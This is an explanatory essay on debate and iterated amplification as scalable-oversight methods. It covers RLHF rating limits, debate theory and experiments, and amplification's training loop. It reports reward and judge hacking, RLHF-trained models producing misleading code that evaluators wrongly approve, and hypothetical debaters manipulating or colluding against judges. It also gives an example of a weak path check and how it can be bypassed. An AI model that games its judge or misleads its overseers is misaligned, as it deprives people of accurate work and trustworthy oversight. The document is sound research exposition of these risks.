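# Debate and iterated amplification as alignment methods, and why they depend on how capable the models are

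## Why the judge needs help

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge reliably unaided. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both as training methods in 2018. In debate, two models argue and a weaker judge picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of the model, and the model then trains on the result. How well either method works depends on how capable the models are. They must be able to argue a case or split up a problem, but if they are far too strong, the judge may be unable to follow them.

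### Training on judgments

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by rewarding some of its outputs more than others, so someone or something has to decide which outputs deserve more reward. Sometimes a program can do this, for example by running tests on code or checking the answer to a sum. No such program exists for judging a short story or the design of an experiment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that for this kind of work, developers rely heavily on ratings from human experts or other models.

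The usual way to train on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a version close to the one behind ChatGPT. The model writes several outputs for the same input, and paid contractors rate them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. The reward model replaces the contractors at this stage because training needs so many ratings that paying people for all of them would be too expensive. RLHF assumes that rating an answer is easier than writing a good one.

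Developers can also have a language model do the rating, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that a natural judge for a new model is one from the previous generation, which would make the judge weaker than the model it rates. People are still involved, though. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection among the jobs it gives to crowd workers.

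McAleese and colleagues give a small example of an answer that is hard to rate. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's full path starts with the name of the permitted folder. The check looks sensible and blocks the obvious intrusions, but it also lets through anything in a folder called /safedir-old, whose path starts with the same characters. An attacker could also get past it with a symbolic link, which sits inside the permitted folder and points to a file elsewhere. A rater who misses these flaws gives the answer full marks. The reward model then learns to rate such code highly, and the next round of training produces more of it.

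A flaw is harder to find in a program of several thousand lines than in a few lines of code, because the rater has much more to read in the same time. OpenAI's raters reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that language models caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted than the raters did. Their models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

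Missed errors would do limited harm if they were random, but training makes them systematic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes the true reward (whether the answer is correct), the human reward (how a person with only a few minutes rates it) and the training reward (an automatic score that imitates the person's rating). Training optimizes only the training reward. As long as all three agree, the model gets better at the task. When a hurried person would approve a wrong answer, however, the model is rewarded for an answer that only looks right.

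Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then asked people to judge the outputs under a time limit. After training, evaluators approved more programs, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of incorrect programs that evaluators wrongly approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tend to write.

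Those numbers may be unreliable, because Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found faults in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on ICLR Blogposts. In the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough to settle the question, and the reward model received none of the story. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault. When they repaired one version of the reading task and moved to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour did not appear in their automatic measures, though they did not rerun the study with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed products trained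 on users' reactions. The size of the effect in an ordinary RLHF pipeline is therefore uncertain, but the mechanism is not in doubt. Their repair even illustrates it, since accuracy stayed close to chance in the runs where the stories remained cut.

Experiments with AI judges give cleaner evidence. Kenton and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. They used the correct answers only for measurement. With no critic to review the solutions, the model's reward kept climbing while its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, and the judge got steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This is judge hacking, in which a model wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. Reward hacking is the broader term for exploiting any flaw in a reward. A developer without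 the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

Human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations. A model judging code can also take shortcuts. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an evaluator built on Alibaba's Qwen-Plus often read the code without running any tests, and passed code that looked plausible but did not work.

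### Using the model to check the model

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. But if a second grandmaster points out the bad move and plays the reply that exploits it, the novice may well be able to follow, even with no chance of finding the mistake alone.

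Debate and amplification share the hope that, with help, a judge can evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving propose using the AI itself, or a separate one, to point out flaws in whatever the AI suggests, much as expert witnesses argue before a jury that knows less than they do. The file-checking function shows why this might work. Finding the hole takes some knowledge of how paths behave, but once a critic has written "try a file in /safedir-old", anyone who can run the function can confirm the hole in a minute. Amplification would split the question about this function into smaller ones, since "does this line keep out every other folder?" is easier to answer than "is this program safe?".

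The idea has some support in practice. OpenAI has a model review every code change proposed inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reviewer catches a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. A model may have to search widely to write a correct change, but it needs only one good counterexample to show that a change is wrong. The helper can also be wrong, though. The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, so a judge who gets help must also check whether the help is right.

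### Three ways in which capability matters

A critic can help the judge only if it is able to find the flaw and explain it in terms the judge can follow. Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that attempts at debate had been "really limited by the quality of the model". In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In two of the five pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, and debate added nothing. The minimum ability a critic needs therefore depends partly on the judge, since a critic that would help a beginner may not help an expert.

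Debate also works better when the two debaters are evenly matched. If one argues much better than the other, the verdict may reflect skill rather than truth, as in a trial where only one side can afford a good lawyer. Self-play, in which a model trains by competing against copies of itself, gives the debaters equal ability, but one role can still be easier than the other. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both the author of a solution and its critic, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by writing at great length, which swayed the judge. The researchers had to cap the length of its critiques.

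The capability gap is the difference in ability between the debaters and the judge. Debate is meant for cases with such a gap, since a judge as capable as the debaters could answer the question without them. As the gap widens, the judge can gain more from help but is less able to tell good help from bad. At some point, an argument may depend on a step that the judge cannot assess, however well the debaters explain it. A debater far more capable than the judge may also find errors in the judge's reasoning that nobody knew about.

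These three can conflict. If stronger models replace both debaters and the judge stays the same, the debaters clear the minimum more easily, but the gap between them and the judge grows. When the judge is a person, this happens with every new generation of models, because people do not improve at the same pace. Evidence that debate needs strong models is therefore compatible with evidence that it fails when the models are too strong. An experiment that changes only the debaters changes both how far they are above the minimum and how far they are ahead of the judge.

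### Testing with known answers

Such a method is hard to test on questions nobody can answer, because nobody can tell whether the judge reached the right answer. Researchers therefore use questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, and measure judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict matches the known answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a related design called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability lies between that of a weaker group of people and that of a group of experts. The weaker group works with the model, and the experimenter checks whether the results meet the experts' standard. Most debate experiments use an answer key instead of experts.

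The experimenter still has to create a gap between the debaters and the judge, and one way is to hide information from the judge. OpenAI did this with images in 2018, when language models were too weak to debate. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only a few pixels that the debaters chose. In the later hidden-text setting, only the debaters can read the source text, which is often a story of several thousand words with a question about the plot. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could quote from the text, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real.

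The alternative is to show the debaters and the judge the same material but use a smaller model as the judge. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, had Gemini 3.1 Pro debate a set of abstract visual puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash judge the debates. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%.

Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to create a clean gap between the judge and the debaters. But it is an odd stand-in for the problem debate is meant to solve, because a single well-chosen quotation can close that gap, while no quotation will make a weak judge good at mathematics. Elasky and colleagues observe that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain in hidden-text experiments comes from fetching evidence rather than better checking. Results about judges who lack information therefore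 need further argument before they can be applied to judges who lack skill, and vice versa.

Judge accuracy with debate needs a baseline. The simplest is the judge's accuracy when answering without any help. Where there is a hidden text, researchers can also let the judge read all of it, which shows roughly how well that judge could do with full information. Leaving out the judge-alone figure can make debate look much better than it is. In one setting of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 90.4% of questions correctly with debate and 84.85% without it.

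The other standard comparison is consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the same structure as a common situation outside the laboratory, where a person decides whether to accept what a single model has told them. In the original form, the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

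Beating that version proves less than it seems to, because a judge who always believes the consultant will score exactly 50%, and a typical adviser isn't ordered to defend falsehoods. Several researchers therefore prefer open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give. But this can inflate the judge's score. In the 2024 experiments, the consultant picked the right answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 88%. Accuracy on the questions the consultant gets wrong is a better measure of judging. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about as easily convinced on those questions as on the others, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes.

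Many of these studies, including the one from 2024, are inference-only experiments, in which researchers prompt models to debate but do not train them to win. This costs far less than training, and it makes sense to check that models can play the roles before spending money on training them. But the models in the 2024 study had already been through RLHF that rewarded honesty, among other things, which may have weakened their arguments for false answers. Debate's theoretical guarantees also apply only to debaters that have been fully trained on the judge's verdicts. Prompted debates test how well a judge performs against models that have not been trained to persuade it.

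## How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described the debate game in a 2018 OpenAI paper. Irving explains where the idea came from in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had pictured one model that answers questions and a second that explains the answers to a person. But the explanations might also be hard to follow, so a third model would have to explain those, and so on without end. Then DeepMind's program AlphaGo became very strong at the board game Go. Irving realised that if each new model looked for flaws in what the previous one had said, the chain became a two-player game, which machine learning was already good at.

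### The rules

Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. If both could score well together, they might learn not to challenge each other's false statements.

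Alice and Bob each choose which answer to defend, and they may choose the same one, so neither has to argue for an answer it thinks is false. The hope is that each model will choose the answer it can best defend, and that this will be the true one.

The models learn by self-play, as programs had already done with Go and chess, so Alice and Bob improve together. At first, each only has to beat an opponent that argues badly, but weak arguments stop winning as the opponent gets better. As in RLHF, a reward model would learn from human verdicts and judge most of the debates.

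After training, the developer can use a debater's opening answer without running the rest of the debate, because a model that has learned to expect attacks should open with an answer that survives them. The same expectation would let a short debate cover a long piece of work. Irving's example is a 300-page book with one malicious argument buried in the middle. The rival debater can point to the bad passage and win, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole book. The best opening move is to write a book without such a passage.

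### The holiday example

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and the judge can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob says Bali. It sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought of that, and now prefers Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

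The debate began with every possible destination and has narrowed to how long it takes to get a passport, which the judge can look up. If Alice can't add anything that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge changed sides at every turn and would have been wrong to stop as soon as they felt sure. A debate should instead end when one debater sees no point in continuing.

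The debate leaves out many considerations, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers. Alice also can't switch from Alaska to Hawaii once Bali looks strong. Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, so switching counts as defeat. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument, although friends planning a trip would want to hear about Hawaii. Alice should therefore open with Hawaii if it is the best choice.

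Alice and Bob are not playing very well here. A perfect Alice would have foreseen the reply about expedited passports and never opened with Alaska. Two perfect debaters would both name the best destination immediately and have little left to argue about. In a fully trained system, the arguments would matter mostly as a threat that deters debaters from opening with dishonest answers.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

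The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Lying here means arguing for something false, whatever goes on inside the model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. If the claim is true, they hope the game has an honest Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training can find it, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures.

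Irving describes a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The judge had some technical background but didn't know the field. A debater who gave a false definition of NP would lose immediately, since the opponent could point to the Wikipedia article. A more careful liar might define the terms correctly but still claim that quantum computers can solve all these problems. The honest debater would then ask for the algorithm. If the liar has none, the claim looks unsupported. Any algorithm the liar invents must contain a mistake, and the honest debater can keep asking about ever smaller parts of it until the mistake is a line of algebra that the judge can check.

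The honest debater must notice that something is wrong, work out which step is at fault, and explain the fault in terms the judge can follow before the turns run out. Irving's example of failure is a debate about whether black swans exist. Suppose there is exactly one in the world. Alice says there are none and challenges Bob to produce one. A capable enough Bob would find the swan and win, but if he can't find it, the false claim stands, and the judge can't distinguish the debate from one in which Alice was right.

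In one respect, the rules help the honest debater. In competitive debating, a team loses points for leaving an argument unanswered, but in this game refuting one of the opponent's arguments is enough. A liar therefore needs every statement to withstand attack, because the honest debater can choose the weakest. This rule suits a chain of reasoning, which fails if any step fails. It is less suited to a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, which can still be sound after one is refuted. The paper suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

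### What alternating turns add

To see how far debate could go in principle, the paper replaces the human judge with a computer program that has limited time but never makes mistakes. The program must run in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. The class P consists of the questions that such a program can answer alone.

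If a model supplies evidence with its answer and the judge only has to check it, the judge can handle problems in the class NP. For example, filling in a very large sudoku may take an enormous search, but checking a completed grid is quick. Other claims have no known short evidence. Suppose Alice says that White can force a win from some position in a board game. One game that White wins proves little, because Black may have played badly. A proof would have to cover every reply Black could make, and the number of possible games grows exponentially with their length.

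Having an opponent gets around this. For example, in a two-move game, Alice claims to have an opening that wins whatever Bob does. She can open with A or B, Bob can reply with 1 or 2, and the judge can recognise the winner only after both have moved.

| | Bob replies 1 | Bob replies 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice opens A | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Alice opens B | Alice wins | Alice wins |

Bob chooses the reply to Alice's opening move. If Alice opens with A, Bob can win by replying with 2, so she has to open with B. If Alice chose both moves, she could show the judge A followed by 1, and A would seem to work. The judge sees only one of the four possible games, but its result settles the claim because each player has looked for their own best line. The judge would still need to watch only one game if there were ten options at each of twenty moves, which would make a hundred billion billion possible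 games.

In symbols, Alice's claim is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). For the question q, there is a move x such that, for every reply y, the judge H decides in Alice's favor. With a single move, the claim is ∃x H(q, x), and debate can answer questions in NP. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The mathematics behind this is older than AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of unlimited players convincing a limited judge to work on alternating computations from 1981.

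One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers, shown here with small numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Alice might claim four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are really two. Bob points to the upper half. Alice has to split that too, and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the second group. Two rounds later, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and Bob wins because the judge can check that 15 is divisible by 3.

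The judge has checked four sums and tested one number. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would check a hundred sums and test one number, instead of testing about 10³⁰ numbers one by one. The same halving works for a long simulation, where Bob keeps pointing to the half that contains the error until a single step remains.

The judge may not need to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let Alice write out a whole calculation and Bob point to a single step. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and the few values involved in that step, which comes to 23 bits for a calculation of about a million elementary logical operations. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

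In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a judge can also solve any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted expert instead of two debaters, if the judge chooses some of the questions at random. But in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that this result requires a task with an exact mathematical definition. It doesn't cover tasks where the answer depends on human judgments that nobody can write out as a program. They show that competition between two debaters still allows efficient checking for those tasks.

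### What optimal play assumes

Optimal play means each debater always makes the best move available. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false figure, and for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ this would take a vast amount of work. The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge saves time because the debaters have done the counting. If Bob can't count that far, the procedure doesn't protect against a false total.

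Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras add that the result leaves open whether the dishonest debater gains an advantage when computing power is limited. Under the original rules, a dishonest debater can sometimes make a false argument that an equally capable opponent cannot refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed versions of the game in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, but Li and colleagues note that these versions cover a narrower class of problems.

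Training is also not guaranteed to produce optimal play. According to OpenAI's announcement of the method, self-play worked well for Go and other games, but there is no theoretical guarantee that it will work as well for debate. The theorem covers what optimal debaters could do for a limited judge, but not how far debaters can fall short of optimal play before a false answer starts to win.

### The digit experiment

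OpenAI's 2018 test used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They declared their digits at the start and then took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, six in total in one version of the game and four in the other. The players could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not misreport them. The winner was the player whose digit the judge then rated more likely. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the judge saw six pixels and on 85.2% when the judge saw four.

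These figures overstate how much debate improved the judge's accuracy, because the judge had to choose among all ten digits when shown random pixels but only between two after a debate. The paper also reports a harder version in which the liar doesn't commit to a digit and wins if the judge names any wrong one. The judge must then choose among all ten digits, so the comparison with random pixels is fairer.

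| Pixels shown | Random pixels, ten digits possible | Debate, ten digits possible | Debate, two declared digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

On this comparison, debate adds 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four, roughly half and a third of the headline gains. That is still a real improvement, given that an opponent trying to mislead the judge chose half of the pixels. The paper's explanation is that an image probably contains more pixels that support the truth than pixels that support a lie. The table also shows how much it matters that the liar must commit to one story in advance. The experiment did not compare debate with consultancy, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

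The players chose their moves by search, not by having learned to debate. Before each move, a program with full access to the judge tried out thousands of continuations to find the pixel that would most help its side. For each image, the honest player faced all nine possible lies, and the liar scored a win if any of them worked. The experiment therefore comes close to optimal play against a fixed judge, which the theory assumes, but does not test whether self-play would reach that level.

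The order of play affected the result. In the ten-digit version with four pixels, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when moving second, but only 51.0% when moving first. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model based on this pixel game and derived a rule of thumb that if swapping the order of play makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Declaring the digits in advance cut the gap from about 17 points to about three, which is a large improvement by that standard.

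### Why pixels are not arguments

The digit game tested only whether competing players select useful evidence. Every revealed pixel was genuine, so the judge didn't have to deal with the false, vague or misleading statements that can appear in a debate conducted in sentences. The judge also never had to follow a chain of reasoning or decide whether a conclusion followed from a fact.

Debating with pixels also rules out general claims, which may favour the honest side when they are allowed. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the players can only reveal facts one at a time. Suppose the question is whether twenty features are all present, and they are. The honest player has to reveal every one, while the liar only has to avoid helping. If the honest player has fewer than twenty turns, the judge may side with the liar. In language, the honest player could say "all twenty are present, so name one that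 isn't", and the liar couldn't. Kovařík and Carey suggest that debate may depend heavily on general claims like this, which an opponent can challenge.

OpenAI also built a website where people could try a game closer to real argument. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a third, who can't see it, has to decide which it is. The debaters can say anything they like, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above and below that spot. Bob has to keep finding new explanations that fit everything said so far. Eventually they disagree about a particular pixel, and Alice reveals it.

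Revealing one pixel is enough to decide the game. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he concedes the point. The honest player usually won when OpenAI's staff played this game. But they played only a few informal games on an easy question, and OpenAI notes that inventing a detailed lie is hard for people, so the staff usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information.

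### The authors' own doubts

The paper gives more space to the ways debate could fail than to its experiment. Many of the doubts concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so Bob may be unable to talk a judge out of a popular falsehood. The authors suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training people to judge. They argue that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do, but they don't know whether people are above that level.

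The judge may also fail to understand the debate. The paper gives the example of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729, and Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They go on until they disagree about one small inference, which may still be full of words the judge doesn't know. A careful person can sometimes check the logic of a sentence without knowing what its terms mean, but the paper acknowledges that relying on this will make readers uneasy. A judge might also understand any three consecutive statements in a hundred-statement debate but still lose track of the overall argument.

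When a question is too hard to settle, the best outcome is for a debater to argue this successfully. The proposal is for judges to reward that argument when the debater can justify it, though debate would be useless if it won too often. The reasoning is that an honest "we can't tell" is harmless, while a successful lie could be disastrous.

Some good reasoning doesn't fit the debate format. In the podcast interview, Irving gives the example of the average height of everyone in the world. If Alice and Bob disagree about it, they have to split the world into smaller and smaller regions, as with the primes, so a simple statistic leads to a long debate. They could avoid this by measuring a random sample of people. It is harder to see how they could debate a rain forecast based on intuition from years of weather data, because there may be no single step for the opponent to attack. If debate can't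 make use of this kind of pattern recognition, models trained with it may be weaker than others, and developers may not want them.

A weak debater may also fail to refute a stronger one's lies. Even with self-play, speaking first or second can be an advantage. The paper's remedies include having the debaters speak at the same time, holding each debate twice with the order reversed, and giving one side extra points, as Go does for the player who moves second.

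The debaters might also learn to be honest and then stop practising how to catch lies, because there are none to catch. A debater that went back to lying would then win for a while. Since only winning counts, a debater that is about to lose has a reason to gamble on a misleading argument that works one time in ten. A judge who gave scores instead of a verdict could make such gambles less attractive, but scoring would take more work.

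Irving hopes that judging takes less ability than debating, so that a fairly simple reward model can stand in for human judges. If the reward model needed human-level ability to judge debates, developers would first have to align a human-level model by some other method, which is the problem debate was meant to solve.

The authors concede that training a very capable AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, because a strong enough debater might manipulate the judge instead of informing them. Short statements would make this harder, and the opponent would gain by exposing the manipulation if it noticed in time. The authors considered making the game less adversarial by rewarding both debaters when both were honest. But the judge has no way to measure honesty apart from the debate, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies, and neither would have a reason to expose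 the other.

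## How iterated amplification works and what it asks of the model

In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with help from assistants, which are copies of the model being trained. Someone who can't answer a question alone may still know which smaller questions to ask the assistants. Each round of training lets the assistants help with harder questions.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that nobody can demonstrate or grade directly, such as choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to imitate people's opinions of the designs, but those may be poor, and training it on how real systems turned out would mean waiting ten years for each new result. Splitting the choice into questions about cost, capacity and delays gives the developer another source of training data.

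### The training loop

In the paper, H is the human expert and X is the model in training. Amplifyᴴ(X) means H working with several copies of X, treated as a single system that takes in a question and gives out an answer. X alone answers immediately. Amplifyᴴ(X) takes longer but should answer better, and X learns from the difference. The loop runs as follows:

1. The developer draws a question Q from a large set.
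2. H writes a subquestion that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it. H does this a fixed number of times, and can use earlier answers when choosing the next subquestion.
3. H combines the sub-answers into an answer A.
4. A second model, H′, studies records of steps 2 and 3 and learns to imitate H.
5. H′ takes H's place and works with copies of X on many more questions, which yields a large collection of questions with answers.
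6. X trains to give those answers directly, without any subquestions.
7. The loop starts again with the improved X.

Step 6 is distillation, which trains a model to directly give the answers that a slower, larger process produced. Step 5 saves human time because H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. In practice, the steps run at the same time. H keeps supplying examples because X's answers change as it improves, and H′ has to learn how H would respond to the new answers.

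AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned in a similar way. A slow search through possible moves found better moves than the network's first guess, and the network then learned to guess those moves. But the rules of Go determine who won, while amplification has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines the results. In the transit example, H has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to compare benefits to different groups of passengers. Proponents hope that X learns these value judgements along with the facts.

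### One question over two rounds

One of the paper's tasks works like a puzzle with lockers. Each of eight lockers contains a slip of paper with the number of another locker:

| Locker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the slip | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The question is which locker you reach if you start at locker 3 and follow six slips. H can open lockers one at a time and knows one trick, splitting a long walk into two walks of half the length, plus one extra step if the number of steps is odd.

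In the first round, X answers at random, so H can't yet answer the six-step question by asking X about two walks of three steps. But H can answer three-step questions without help. Starting from locker 3, H opens lockers 3, 5 and 8 and arrives at 6. X trains on many examples like this and learns to answer two-step and three-step questions immediately.

In the second round, H returns to the six-step question and asks X where a three-step walk from locker 3 ends. X answers 6. H then asks where a three-step walk from locker 6 ends, and X answers 2, so H gives 2 as the answer to the original question. X trains on this and similar answers until it can handle walks of up to seven steps directly. A third round would extend this to fifteen steps, and a fifth to sixty-three, although H never does more than split a walk in two and add a step.

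### The ideal limit

Suppose distillation loses nothing and H asks three subquestions each time. After one round, X is as good as H working alone. After two rounds, it is as good as H with three assistants who are each as good as H, a team of four. After three rounds, each assistant has three assistants of their own, for a team of thirteen. After ten rounds, X matches a team of 29,524 copies of H, and after twenty, a team of about 1.7 billion. Christiano and colleagues describe the aim as a model that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

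If the rounds never stop, the result is a person who can consult unlimited copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It defines the answer that X should approximate. Irving explains in the Future of Life Institute interview that this definition is useful because a developer would ideally want the answer a person would reach after thinking about the question for a very long time. Nobody can think for that long, but many people who each think briefly about one part might come close.

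Distillation means H asks only three subquestions in each round, however large the imaginary team has become. Without it, every extra level would triple the work. But X learns only from the answers, so it may solve the problem in a completely different way from H. *Factored Cognition*, a guide by the nonprofit research lab Ought, distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise each step of the reasoning, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. Amplification uses the first kind to produce training data for the second. A person can inspect how the team reached an answer, but can't inspect X's reasoning in the same way.

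Christiano and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. A model confined to H's method might lose out to one trained without that limit.

### The algorithmic experiments

The paper tested the loop on five puzzles with exact answers. A small program stood in for H and split the questions by fixed rules. The model began with small puzzles and moved to larger ones whenever it could predict at least 85% of its training answers.

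| Task | What the model had to work out | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where a walk of up to 63 steps ends, with up to 64 lockers | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label on the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
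| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning, using tens of millions of questions with their correct answers. Amplification used only the splitting program and simple lookups, such as opening one locker, without correct answers to the full questions. The model trained this way learned all five tasks, with modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. The extra computation went into producing the training answers, each of which required three to ten calls to both X and H′.

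Amplification needed so little from the expert because the rules for splitting tasks were much simpler than the tasks themselves. A walk can be halved the same way for every arrangement of lockers, even though where it ends depends on the arrangement.

The experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions, because a program split the puzzle questions and always did so correctly. The puzzles also came with a ready-made set of questions that covered every subquestion the program would ask. A developer would have to assemble such a set for a realistic task. Christiano and Amodei, announcing the method for OpenAI, described the work as preliminary and expected later versions to use feedback from real people.

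### What the model must be able to do

Amplification depends on the decomposition assumption that a person coordinating several copies of the model X can do better than one copy. If they can't, the combined system, Amplifyᴴ(X), gives no better answers than X and training stalls.

Christiano and colleagues argue that needing several copies of X to outperform one is a modest requirement. Companies often outperform individuals, even though their staff have conflicting interests and have to work at the same time. Copies of X can instead work one after another, and each is trained only to answer the question in front of it. The teamwork can also be very inefficient, since X still has something to learn from if ten copies together do 10% better than one.

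In the transit example, H could split the problem by asking which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to questions about construction and maintenance, and the one about construction leads to a search for similar projects elsewhere. H or another copy of X then weighs the results. A copy with even a few of these findings should judge the designs better than one with none.

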